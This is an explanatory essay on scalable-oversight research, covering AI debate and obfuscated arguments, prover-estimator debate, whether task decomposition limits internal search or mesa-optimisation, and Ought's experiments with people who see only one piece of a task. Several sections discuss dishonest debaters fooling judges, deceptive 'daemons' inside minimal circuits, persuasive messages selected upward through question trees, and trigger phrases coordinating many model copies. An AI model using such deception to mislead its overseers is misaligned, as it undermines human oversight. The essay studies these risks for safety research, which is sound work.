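| left | right | White wins | Black wins |
| right | left | White wins | White wins |
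| right | right | Black wins | Black wins |

Alice claims that White can force a win and plays White, while Bob denies it and plays Black. Alice goes left, Bob goes right, and Alice goes left. The judge looks up only the entry for that sequence of moves and sees that White wins. If Bob had gone left instead, Alice would have won by going right.

White wins in four of the eight outcomes, so the judge would learn nothing from one picked at random. The outcome Alice and Bob reached is good evidence because both were trying to win. If Alice had carelessly started with a move to the right, Bob would have gone right too, and the judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion. If White had no winning move, Bob would have a good reply to anything Alice tried, so the judge could learn that none exists without reading the enormous proof.

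The number of turns determines which questions a debate can settle. An idealised judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If Alice can make one statement, the judge can check it as a certificate, which extends the range to NP. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob gives, written ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

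Debate also works on questions that don't look like games. Suppose Alice says that there are at least seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Alice has to say how they divide between the two halves of the range, and claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the upper half has only two, and challenges that count. Alice now claims two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the count for 9 to 12. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10 and another in 11 and 12. Bob challenges the claim about 9 and 10, so Alice has to call one of them prime, and the judge sees that neither is, because 9 is 3 × 3 and 10 is 2 × 5. The judge only added small numbers and checked the last claim. A range a billion times as long would take 30 more rounds.

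The same halving lets a judge check a trillion-step chain in about 40 rounds, as long as no step involves chance. The debaters still have to know the intermediate results, so debate saves only the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can decide can be decided with only about log n queries by the judge, where n is the length of the question. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 20 queries for a question a million symbols long.

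In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels to show it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the proposal depends on the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Arguments with one bad step

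Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a lie could be very hard to refute, because a dishonest debater could often build a large argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because it leads from something true to something false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true. So exactly one is wrong, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can then split both assertions the same way, using new statements B and C, to get four assertions with one error among them. Ten rounds produce 1,024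 assertions. Bob knows that F is false and that one of the 1,024 is wrong, but has to guess which one.

More intelligence doesn't necessarily help Bob. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. Fast tests can show that it is composite without revealing a factor. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and know that Alice is lying, but Bob can't identify an interval that contains a factor without doing much of the work of factoring the number. A debate that follows one path will nearly always end with the judge correctly confirming that some particular number isn't a factor.

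Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than following the proof that the test works. They worried more about the physics debates. A dishonest debater would pick a related subclaim that was very likely to be true if their answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, argue that the subclaim supported their answer, and repeat. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

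Honest arguments often looked no better. Two honest argument trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of each tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If an argument has 30 steps that all have to hold, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is only about 74% likely. In both kinds of debate, the judge therefore sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and another who says there must be one somewhere, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly turn out to be right.

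Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to check for flaws at random, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is much like NP except that the checker can use randomness. The debaters might as well write out the whole proof for someone to check. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of many things without being able to give a layperson an argument of that kind in a reasonable time.

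Amplification has the same problem, according to a reply under the post. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree that uses such a division and gets a wrong answer can be impossible to tell from a sound one unless somebody unpacks it all. This creates a second risk for problems whose divisions are hard to find, because if people let a model propose the division instead, it may hide an error.

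One response is to accept the limit and make the honest side's job feasible within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who may use exponentially many. The debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written-out version of a computation can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

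### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short path through the tree and makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and in the last round the human judge decides the matter directly.

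Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. Bob estimates that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but together the estimates still imply that the main claim is false, so Bob is consistent. If Alice picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the one time in ten when the subclaim is the false one. The average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps Alice.

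If Bob doubts a true claim, the doubt has to show up in the estimates for some subclaim, then for a smaller one, until it reaches something the judge can check. An honest Alice can then win, because the rewards grow each round and catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. But if the main claim is too sensitive to small changes in its subclaims, Bob can avoid being caught by spreading the doubt so thinly that no single estimate is far off.

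To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. They call a division ρ-stable if a probability of error of at most ε in each subclaim's answer guarantees a probability of error of at most ρε in the main answer. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if 100 of the 400 are flawed. If those 100 could equally well be any of the 400, each of them has only a 1/4 chance of being flawed, yet the conclusion is overturned with certainty, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, a 1/10 chance of error in each step can be enough, so ρ is 10.

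This number largely determines how much compute training takes. In a tree d levels deep, training needs roughly ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. With ten levels, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 2 and ten billion if ρ is 10. Ten billion is no better than choosing one of ten subclaims at random at every level.

Alice must also be able to answer all the subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she tells the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because Alice still can't gain by being dishonest.

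Bob's job may be harder than this suggests. The theorem allows Bob a computation built from calls to Alice's own strategy, and its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find one another way.

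*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other researchers, and the discussion brought out further assumptions. Irving said that Alice and Bob must be the same or similar models, since a much stronger Alice could steer the argument in ways Bob couldn't defend against. One commenter asked what would happen if the judge always found pleasant claims more probable than unpleasant ones. Alice could then write subclaims that exploit the bias, and Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

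Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, which the protocol doesn't do for the examples in the original post. Stability excludes any argument where errors add up, including a proof that needs all its steps. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Barnes's objection still largely applies, since an argument whose steps must all hold still has the worst possible ρ.

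There may be a way around this for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also proved that, with enough independent evidence, a kind of majority vote always makes a stable argument possible. But a judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, and three studies that reused the same faulty data would count as only one piece of evidence.

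How often honest debaters can find stable arguments is an empirical question. Pfau suggested testing it with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

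## Theory: whether small subtasks limit search inside the model

A subtask that needs no search, such as computing 12−5, may still go to a model that can search. Theorists have tried to estimate how likely a model is to search internally, based on the task and the training method. That likelihood seems to depend less on how small each subtask is than on how many different subtasks one model must handle.

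### A budget of bits

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves a set of candidates, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can use its bits to tune the model's heuristics or to build a search procedure into the model, which then contributes more bits every time the model runs.

Suppose the model will meet N kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and building a model that can search with x bits costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into heuristics, which have to cover all N situations. The search doesn't have to be shared out like this, because the model can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

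(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, as long as f(x) is no more than P.

They don't specify f. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the one before. The total is then largest at x = N/2, up to a cap of x = 100, where search uses all of P.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
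|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds only a quarter of a percent with 10 situations, but with 1,000 it gives each situation ten times as many bits, and training puts nothing into heuristics.

In this example a little search is always better than none, because the first few bits used for it take almost nothing away from the heuristics. This probably makes search look too easy to learn. Training improves a model through small changes, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. We can represent this crudely by requiring an extra 2,500 bits for any search. With 10 situations, the best searching model would then get only 752.5 bits per situation, against 1,000 for pure heuristics. Search would beat pure heuristics only with more than 100 situations,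 so a narrow enough task would produce a model that doesn't search at all.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague, because people can count situations more or less finely. The formula also assumes that the situations have nothing in common. There are 100 ways to add two single digits, but one rule covers them all, so N here is closer to 1 than to 100. N should count the separate rules a model would need, and nobody knows how to count those for a task like reviewing medical papers. The formula is more useful for showing which changes favour search than for predicting how much a real model will search.

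### Many narrow models or one broad one

A model that only checks whether a paper describes a randomised trial meets far fewer kinds of situation than one that does the whole review. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might reduce the chance of internal search by restricting the tasks they train on. They could build many separate AI services instead of one general system, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed. As Ought noted, Drexler's services have clear roles but each is trained on outcomes, so this isn't quite process-based training.

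The same formula suggests how much extra training restricting tasks could require. Suppose 100 specialists divide up the 1,000 situations, ten each, and share the 10,000 bits of training equally. Each specialist gets 100 bits, its best x is 5, and every situation gets (100 − 25)/10 + 5 = 12.5 bits, compared with 100 for the single broad model in the table. To match the broad model, each specialist would need 975 bits, which is nearly ten times as much training in total. The broad model needs less because it learns its search once and uses it in every situation. The tenfold gap comes from invented numbers and would shrink if the situations had more in common. But if restricting tasks requires any extra training in practice, developers have a reason not to do it.

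Most schemes for factored cognition don't use specialists. In the amplification procedure of Christiano and colleagues, a single model X answers every subquestion in the tree. These might include finding the interest rate on a city's debt, estimating how many people would ride a tram, and adding numbers. Each context is small, but the model must handle all of them, so N depends on the variety in the whole tree.

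Splitting the work more finely reduces the variety of situations the model faces only if the same few kinds of step recur. Steps did recur this way in Ought's lambda calculus trial, so a table of stored actions could replace the person. If the steps are small but all different, the model faces at least as many kinds of situation as before.

X could become a mesa-optimiser even though it only learns to imitate answers and doesn't act in the world. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, but a reader of their online version pointed out that a model that only learns to predict could also become a mesa-optimiser if its data were diverse enough. Hubinger and colleagues also worried about tasks that involve predicting people. People plan, so a model that predicts them well may have to represent planning, and could then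 reuse that machinery for its own planning. Amplification includes such a task, because a second model learns to imitate how the human chooses subquestions.

Even a very narrow task can favour search if training is strongly biased towards models with short descriptions. A list of every turn through one long maze is longer than a procedure for solving any maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on a single maze could therefore produce a general maze-solver.

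### Too little time to search

A preference for fast models should instead discourage search, because searching usually takes longer than looking up a ready-made rule. This is one reason to limit how much a model can compute on each step.

A time limit caps x in the formula. If N is 1,000 and the model has time for only 5 bits of search, it still does best by using all 5, which gives it about 15 bits per situation instead of 10. The limit therefore weakens search but doesn't make it pointless. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model that can save intermediate results and return to them later effectively has more time, which favours search. By this reasoning, search is much less constrained in a model that can write pages of notes before answering a small question than in one that has to answer at once.

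A stronger claim would be that the fastest solution never contains a dangerous kind of search. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks this about the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem. The worry is that the circuit might contain a daemon, Christiano's term for a goal-directed program inside the model that does its job only because this happens to serve its own goals. If the daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and simply predict well, which would also remove the daemon's opportunity to decide otherwise.

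This intuition rules out only reasoning about whether to do the task. The smallest circuit that plays good chess might still have to compare moves. Hubinger and colleagues went further and conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser, though they called this speculative.

Christiano described two obstacles to a proof. The first was that nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. The second was that the natural proof would give a method for shrinking any circuit that contains a daemon, but someone could scramble a circuit cryptographically so that no efficient method would work. Christiano also doubted that the answer would apply directly to real training, which strongly favours simple programs rather than fast ones.

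One commenter suggested a counterexample in which a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and the opponent knows that the later games will differ from the ones used in training. The opponent can play the training games in the style of an agent whose strategy sets a trap for the later games. Even the smallest accurate predictor then has to contain that agent. This is a problem for subtasks that involve predicting a clever adversary, but not for simple arithmetic such as subtracting 5 from 12.

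Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argued that the conjecture also fails for tasks that involve learning, such as classifying an image using a new set of labelled examples each time. A table of answers would have to grow with every new set of examples, but a learning procedure would stay the same size. With enough such tasks, the smallest circuit would plausibly have to learn, which means searching through possible models for one that fits the examples. The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but the model it finds need not be small or fast. If that model fits the examples but does something harmful in other situations, the smallest circuit will do the same harm.

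A commenter objected that a circuit with the right answers built in would be faster still. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write a program that does it directly, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are far too many such functions to store their answers in a table, and it is hard to see what could beat repeatedly stepping downhill. The commenter accepted that a table wouldn't work, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better.

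Addition shows why this is hard to settle. A table of sums for two ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. The procedure children learn at school is much smaller, but it doesn't search either. Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches, or anything specific to deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves on one of them, so does the smallest circuit for a single task that combines them. Whether any such collection exists can still only be judged by plausibility.

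Whether small subtasks limit search inside the model therefore depends largely on whether a step includes learning. Working out 12−5 doesn't include any, but predicting how someone will rate a film from their last 50 ratings does, even though the question is short and the answer is a single number.

### Whether gradient descent favours search

Real training uses gradient descent rather than selecting the smallest circuit. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The network's size, and so the computation it does in one pass, stays fixed. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that this removes much of the reason to expect search.

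Search is attractive when only the length of a program counts. Bogosort, for example, is a very short sorting program that shuffles the cards until they happen to be in order. For eight cards it needs 40,320 shuffles on average, whereas merge sort needs at most 24 comparisons. Programmers tend to write short programs because their time costs more than a computer's. Gradient descent instead has to work within a limit on computation, perhaps 50 steps in a row with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. If the network uses some of those calculations to compare candidates, it has fewer left for running better heuristics. Vendrov therefore expected gradient descent to produce something like a loose bundle of heuristics, and thought its preference for short descriptions was too weak to change this.

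Vendrov allowed for exceptions such as randomly generated mazes, which have no shortcuts to learn, so search takes little computation compared with the alternatives. The argument also covers only search, and a system can pursue a goal without searching. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with its setting and turns the heating on or off without searching through options. A proof that small steps contain no search would therefore not rule out goals in them.

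John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed, partly because he thought Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket might find a free hour in their calendar, pick the shop closest to where they will be, and leave the exact route for later, without listing and scoring complete plans. Wentworth would still call this search, because the same ability can produce a plan for almost any goal. Good search also breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, you might first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A network can do all this with one procedure that accepts any goal, which takes fewer parameters than a separate procedure for each. Wentworth argued that training favours such compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to vary, which makes them easier to find.

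If this is right, factored cognition may encourage the search inside the model that it is supposed to avoid. A tree of questions contains large problems and smaller problems of the same kind. Training one model on all of them gives it close to ideal material for learning a general procedure that calls itself.

Vendrov replied that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, whereas standard search algorithms evaluate millions, and that human planning is therefore "not very search-like". The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. The broader meaning may matter more for safety, since a component that accepts any goal could be dangerous if it got the wrong one, however few options it compared. *Searching for Search* (2022) concluded that researchers didn't really know what counts as search and had very little idea which algorithms networks learn. Researchers have since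 tried to find out by looking inside trained networks.

Vendrov gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through tens of thousands of positions before each move. Its policy network suggests moves without this search, but is trained on the search's results. Vendrov expected that the policy network doesn't search internally, but thought it might go wrong in unfamiliar positions in the same ways as the search it imitates. Amplification likewise trains X on answers that a tree of solvers worked out together. Even if X never learns to search, its answers may still reflect a search for the wrong thing.

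### Search by the whole tree

Developers can also reduce a model's need for hidden search by running an explicit search outside it. Hubinger and colleagues note that if programmers build a tree search into a system, the learned part benefits less from doing its own search. The tree of chess solvers has the same effect, and it leaves a readable record.

Vendrov found readable search less reassuring than many safety researchers would. He thought that people who prefer programs they can read are in effect preferring explicit search with a simple goal, which he considered brittle and more likely to go badly wrong in new situations. Readable rules don't guarantee predictable results, as Rule 110 shows.

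Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a related objection to amplification. The people in a tree could carry out a powerful optimisation algorithm one small step at a time without understanding it or knowing what it was for. Even if they all meant well, the system could still do something terrible, so a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned.

Christiano agreed that the general claim is false and said that his argument didn't rest on it. In his view, systems become misaligned because something selects for it. His goal was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. The goal is reasonable, but the second step is as hard as the first. Someone has to know that the way the agents are combined doesn't select for anything harmful, even when no one inside the tree can see enough to notice.

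Wentworth described one way a tree could select for something nobody intended. Suppose a solver far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the next person up may pass it on, whether or not it is true. Similar messages come up from other branches, and people at each level choose which to forward, so the messages that reach the top are the ones people were most inclined to pass on.

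The amount of selection could be large. If each person consults 100 others, the third level has a million solvers. If all of them sent up a message of this sort and everyone forwarded the most gripping of the 100 they received, the person at the top would get the most gripping of a million messages. That is about 20 bits of selection, although nobody compared more than 100 messages. If only one solver in 10,000 strayed from the question, there would be about 100 such messages and less than 7 bits of selection. The danger depends on how often solvers stray and how readily others forward their messages.

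Wentworth based his pessimism partly on experience with human institutions. Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, doubted that this experience carries over, because economic theories of why organisations work badly nearly all assume that their members have different interests. HCH consists of copies of one person all trying to answer the same question, so Dai asked why their shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't overcome the usual problems. Wentworth answered that the selection of messages doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Even honest people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and answers that leave it out are more likely to spread.

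This is a good reply to the point about interests, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be. Wentworth thought a group that knew about the problem might avoid it, though he wasn't confident. He was more optimistic about groups that could test their claims by experiment. Another participant suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's work on oversight instead of on the question. Wentworth thought the oversight would be about as hard as the alignment problem it was meant to solve.

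Narrow interfaces offer some protection. In the chain with the sealed envelopes, each reply is a number such as 7, which is too short to contain an urgent appeal. But a solver who has to explain why a tram line is risky needs several sentences, and those could also contain a persuasive argument.

### Parts that can't conspire

Deliberate deception could also be spread across many simple parts. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, discusses this possibility within a single network. Analysing neurons one at a time can't rule out deception, even though no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception, like other kinds of thought, depends on how the parts interact. Ruling out deception requires each piece to be harmless on its own and unable to coordinate with the others. The researcher suggests making this precise by requiring the pieces to be both simple and independent.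 A neuron's response to its inputs is simple but not independent, because it is correlated with other neurons' responses and with the same neuron's responses to other inputs.

Trees of subtasks usually fail the second requirement. A million copies of the same model have the same parameters, so whatever makes one misbehave could make them all misbehave at once, even if they exchange no messages. If a phrase in the original question acts as a trigger, every copy whose context includes the phrase can react to it in the same way. Withholding context helps, since a copy that gets only "12−5" doesn't see the phrase.

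This matters for checking as well. Someone who inspects 1,000 steps out of a billion and finds nothing wrong is assuming that the rest are similar. ARC tries to avoid that kind of assumption when it studies trained models. The researcher illustrates the alternative with a sum over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that adds 1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 terms and finds 520 of +1 and 480 of −1. The ordinary estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's cautious method is to start from a guess of zero for every term and correct only the terms that have been checked, which gives an average of 40 divided by about a billion. This estimate is good only if the unchecked terms balance out. When they don't, ARC hopes to find a reason and build it into the calculation.

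For a tree of subtasks, this would mean having a reason to expect the unchecked steps to be sound, beyond the fact that the checked ones were. If the steps are sums, the rules of arithmetic could provide that reason. For steps that a large network performs, it would have to come from understanding the network, and ARC's methods are still far from providing that understanding for real models.

### Search that no step needs

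Splitting a task limits how much search each step needs, but not how much a capable model does. Vendrov's argument depends on computation being scarce, so that every comparison displaces a useful heuristic. A large language model that has to subtract 5 from 12 has plenty of computation left over. Training on that step wouldn't reward extra search, but it wouldn't penalise it either as long as the answer was 7. The model would probably keep whatever procedures it had learned from harder tasks.

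Christiano's plan for amplification is meant to avoid this by keeping each new model only slightly more capable than the system that supervises it. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, guessed that Yudkowsky would say even the first, rather unintelligent model would have to come from a very powerful learning method, because weak methods can't learn to do what people mean. Such a method might already produce unwanted optimisation inside the model, in which case keeping the early tasks easy would not make the early models safe.

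Some designs do limit the search itself. A lookup table can't search, and neither can a network too small or too shallow to compare candidates. A developer could train a separate small model from scratch for each kind of step and give it no memory between steps. Ought hoped that splitting up complex reasoning would make smaller models good enough for many of the parts. Rewarding each step separately would remove a direct incentive to plan beyond that step, but it wouldn't remove any planning ability the model already had.

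These measures suit steps that are easy to specify and recur often. People would most want a broad and capable model for the remaining steps, such as deciding how to divide an unfamiliar question or which of two arguments deserves more attention. If the same model also does the easy steps, it still has its ability to plan while doing them.

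## Experiments with people who see only one piece of a task

Theory doesn't settle how much worse people perform when they can't see the whole task. Several groups have measured this with volunteers, and Ought's first sizeable attempt used programmers.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. The first player got a puzzle, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and code. The handovers continued until someone's program produced the right answer. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One simple puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

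In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The result was better than it sounds. The 48 hours of work amounted to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per puzzle. The average puzzle therefore got 72 minutes, which might not have been enough for one person either. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. One puzzle counts as unsolved even though the players' answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

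The longest chain is better evidence of a real problem. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on pandigital step numbers, which contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by 1. The smallest is 9876543210. Their program tracked which digits had appeared in a number, but one line recorded the first digit as absent. A program with that mistake would leave out 9876543210, whose only 9 is its first digit. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably explains why the chain failed. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly complicated program, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

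One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. Turns were productive when an earlier player had left a small, well-defined job. In a puzzle about primes, for example, one job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Ought noticed that it helped when players used part of their turn to tidy the notes for the next person or write tests for the parts they had finished. But people usually needed several turns to learn this, and most had only a few. Chains of participants did better in the experiment described in *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving*, where each person had 25 minutes to discover tools in a game, starting from what an earlier participant had found. They consistently discovered more tools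 than their predecessors, although those who inherited more tools took longer to recreate them.

Ought didn't draw strong conclusions from the relay. The players were new to this way of working, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it was hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work. Nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. The relay was also a chain, in which each player took over the whole problem from the one before, and Ought was more interested in trees, where each person gets a separate question.

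### When somebody else has divided the work

In *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) had 28 developers work on the same small program, part of an online shop, in four-hour sessions. Fourteen worked alone and could see all the code. The others formed two groups of seven, and each member saw one function at a time with a description of what it should do. Members had 15 minutes to pick one missing behaviour, write a test for it and write the code. Other members then reviewed the result and could reject it.

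A hidden set of tests checked for 39 behaviours. Developers working alone got about 5 right on average, and the groups of seven got 29.5. That is 1.6 behaviours per person-hour alone and 1.2 in a group, so each person produced about a quarter less when they saw only one function at a time. A group still finished more than five times as much as one person in the same session. Reviewers who didn't know which condition the code came from found no significant difference in quality.

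The comparison wasn't entirely even. The lone developers had to set up their tools and work over a remote connection, while the groups had to learn unfamiliar software. Group members could also ask each other questions, so they weren't fully isolated.

More importantly, someone had already divided the shop into functions and described each one, and Aghayi and LaToza didn't count that work. The relay players had to work out how to divide their problems themselves, ten minutes at a time. A shop is also more routine than a mathematical puzzle, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the participant's account that a short turn was productive if somebody had already worked out the next small job.

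### Mosaic

Ought designed Mosaic, its web application for trees of questions, so that people working on one question would not see the rest of the problem. The first version could not divide work among several users. By the end of 2018 Ought had added a scheduler, which assigned questions to users and made sure subquestions were answered before the questions that depended on them. Each question came with a time budget that a person could use or pass on to subquestions. Mosaic could also limit how many characters went in and out of each question.

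Another new feature let some participants see all the background information and work without a time limit. They answered the subquestions that could obviously be split further, so that everyone else could concentrate on those that might not be.

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the participants finished only a few.

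In most sessions people had 90 seconds per question, which made them frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting the text instead, for example to 400 characters of input and 400 of output. This still keeps people from seeing the whole problem but gives them time to think. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It also suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part of factored cognition.

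In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers piece by piece to having them judge answers piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Interesting tasks needed enormous trees. If experts or trained models can already write good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Judgments are also more useful than demonstrations for training a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly, because they show which of the model's own attempts is better.

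In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the writer of an album review thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the entire review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge then chose between their answers in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

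These trees also grew very large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a decision, although 22 people had completed 195 assignments on its 42 subquestions. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest, much as in debate. It had also hoped that people would develop good strategies as they tried to win, but participants mostly found tricks that suited album reviews. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

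### Judging one step of an argument

The next experiment, which Ought described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler because experts wrote the entire argument in advance. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with quotes from the review, and a second expert chose quotes that undermined it.

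The experiment compared arguments of three depths. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the claim and the quotes, which gave about four steps per argument. Some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim with its quotes. Each judge gave a probability for their step, and at least four people judged every step. The argument passed only if all its steps passed.

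People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. With quotes, the results improved:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

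A judge who rejected every claim would have scored 51%. The judges caught most of the false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones.

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the best settings for each depth after seeing the data. The settings determined how to combine the judges' estimates for a step and how high the result had to be. At depth 2, the best rule used almost the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be above 23%, so one sceptical judge could be enough to reject an argument. An argument at this depth received about 32 judgments. If each judge had a 3% chance of wrongly doubting a sound step, a true claim would pass all 32 less than 40% of the time. With two other settings that Ought tried, fewer than 60% of the claims were judged correctly.

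The case for trees depends on deeper trees doing better than shallower ones, but Ought couldn't tell whether trees of depth 2 did better than trees of depth 1. Some of the judges at depth 2 also had more text to read.

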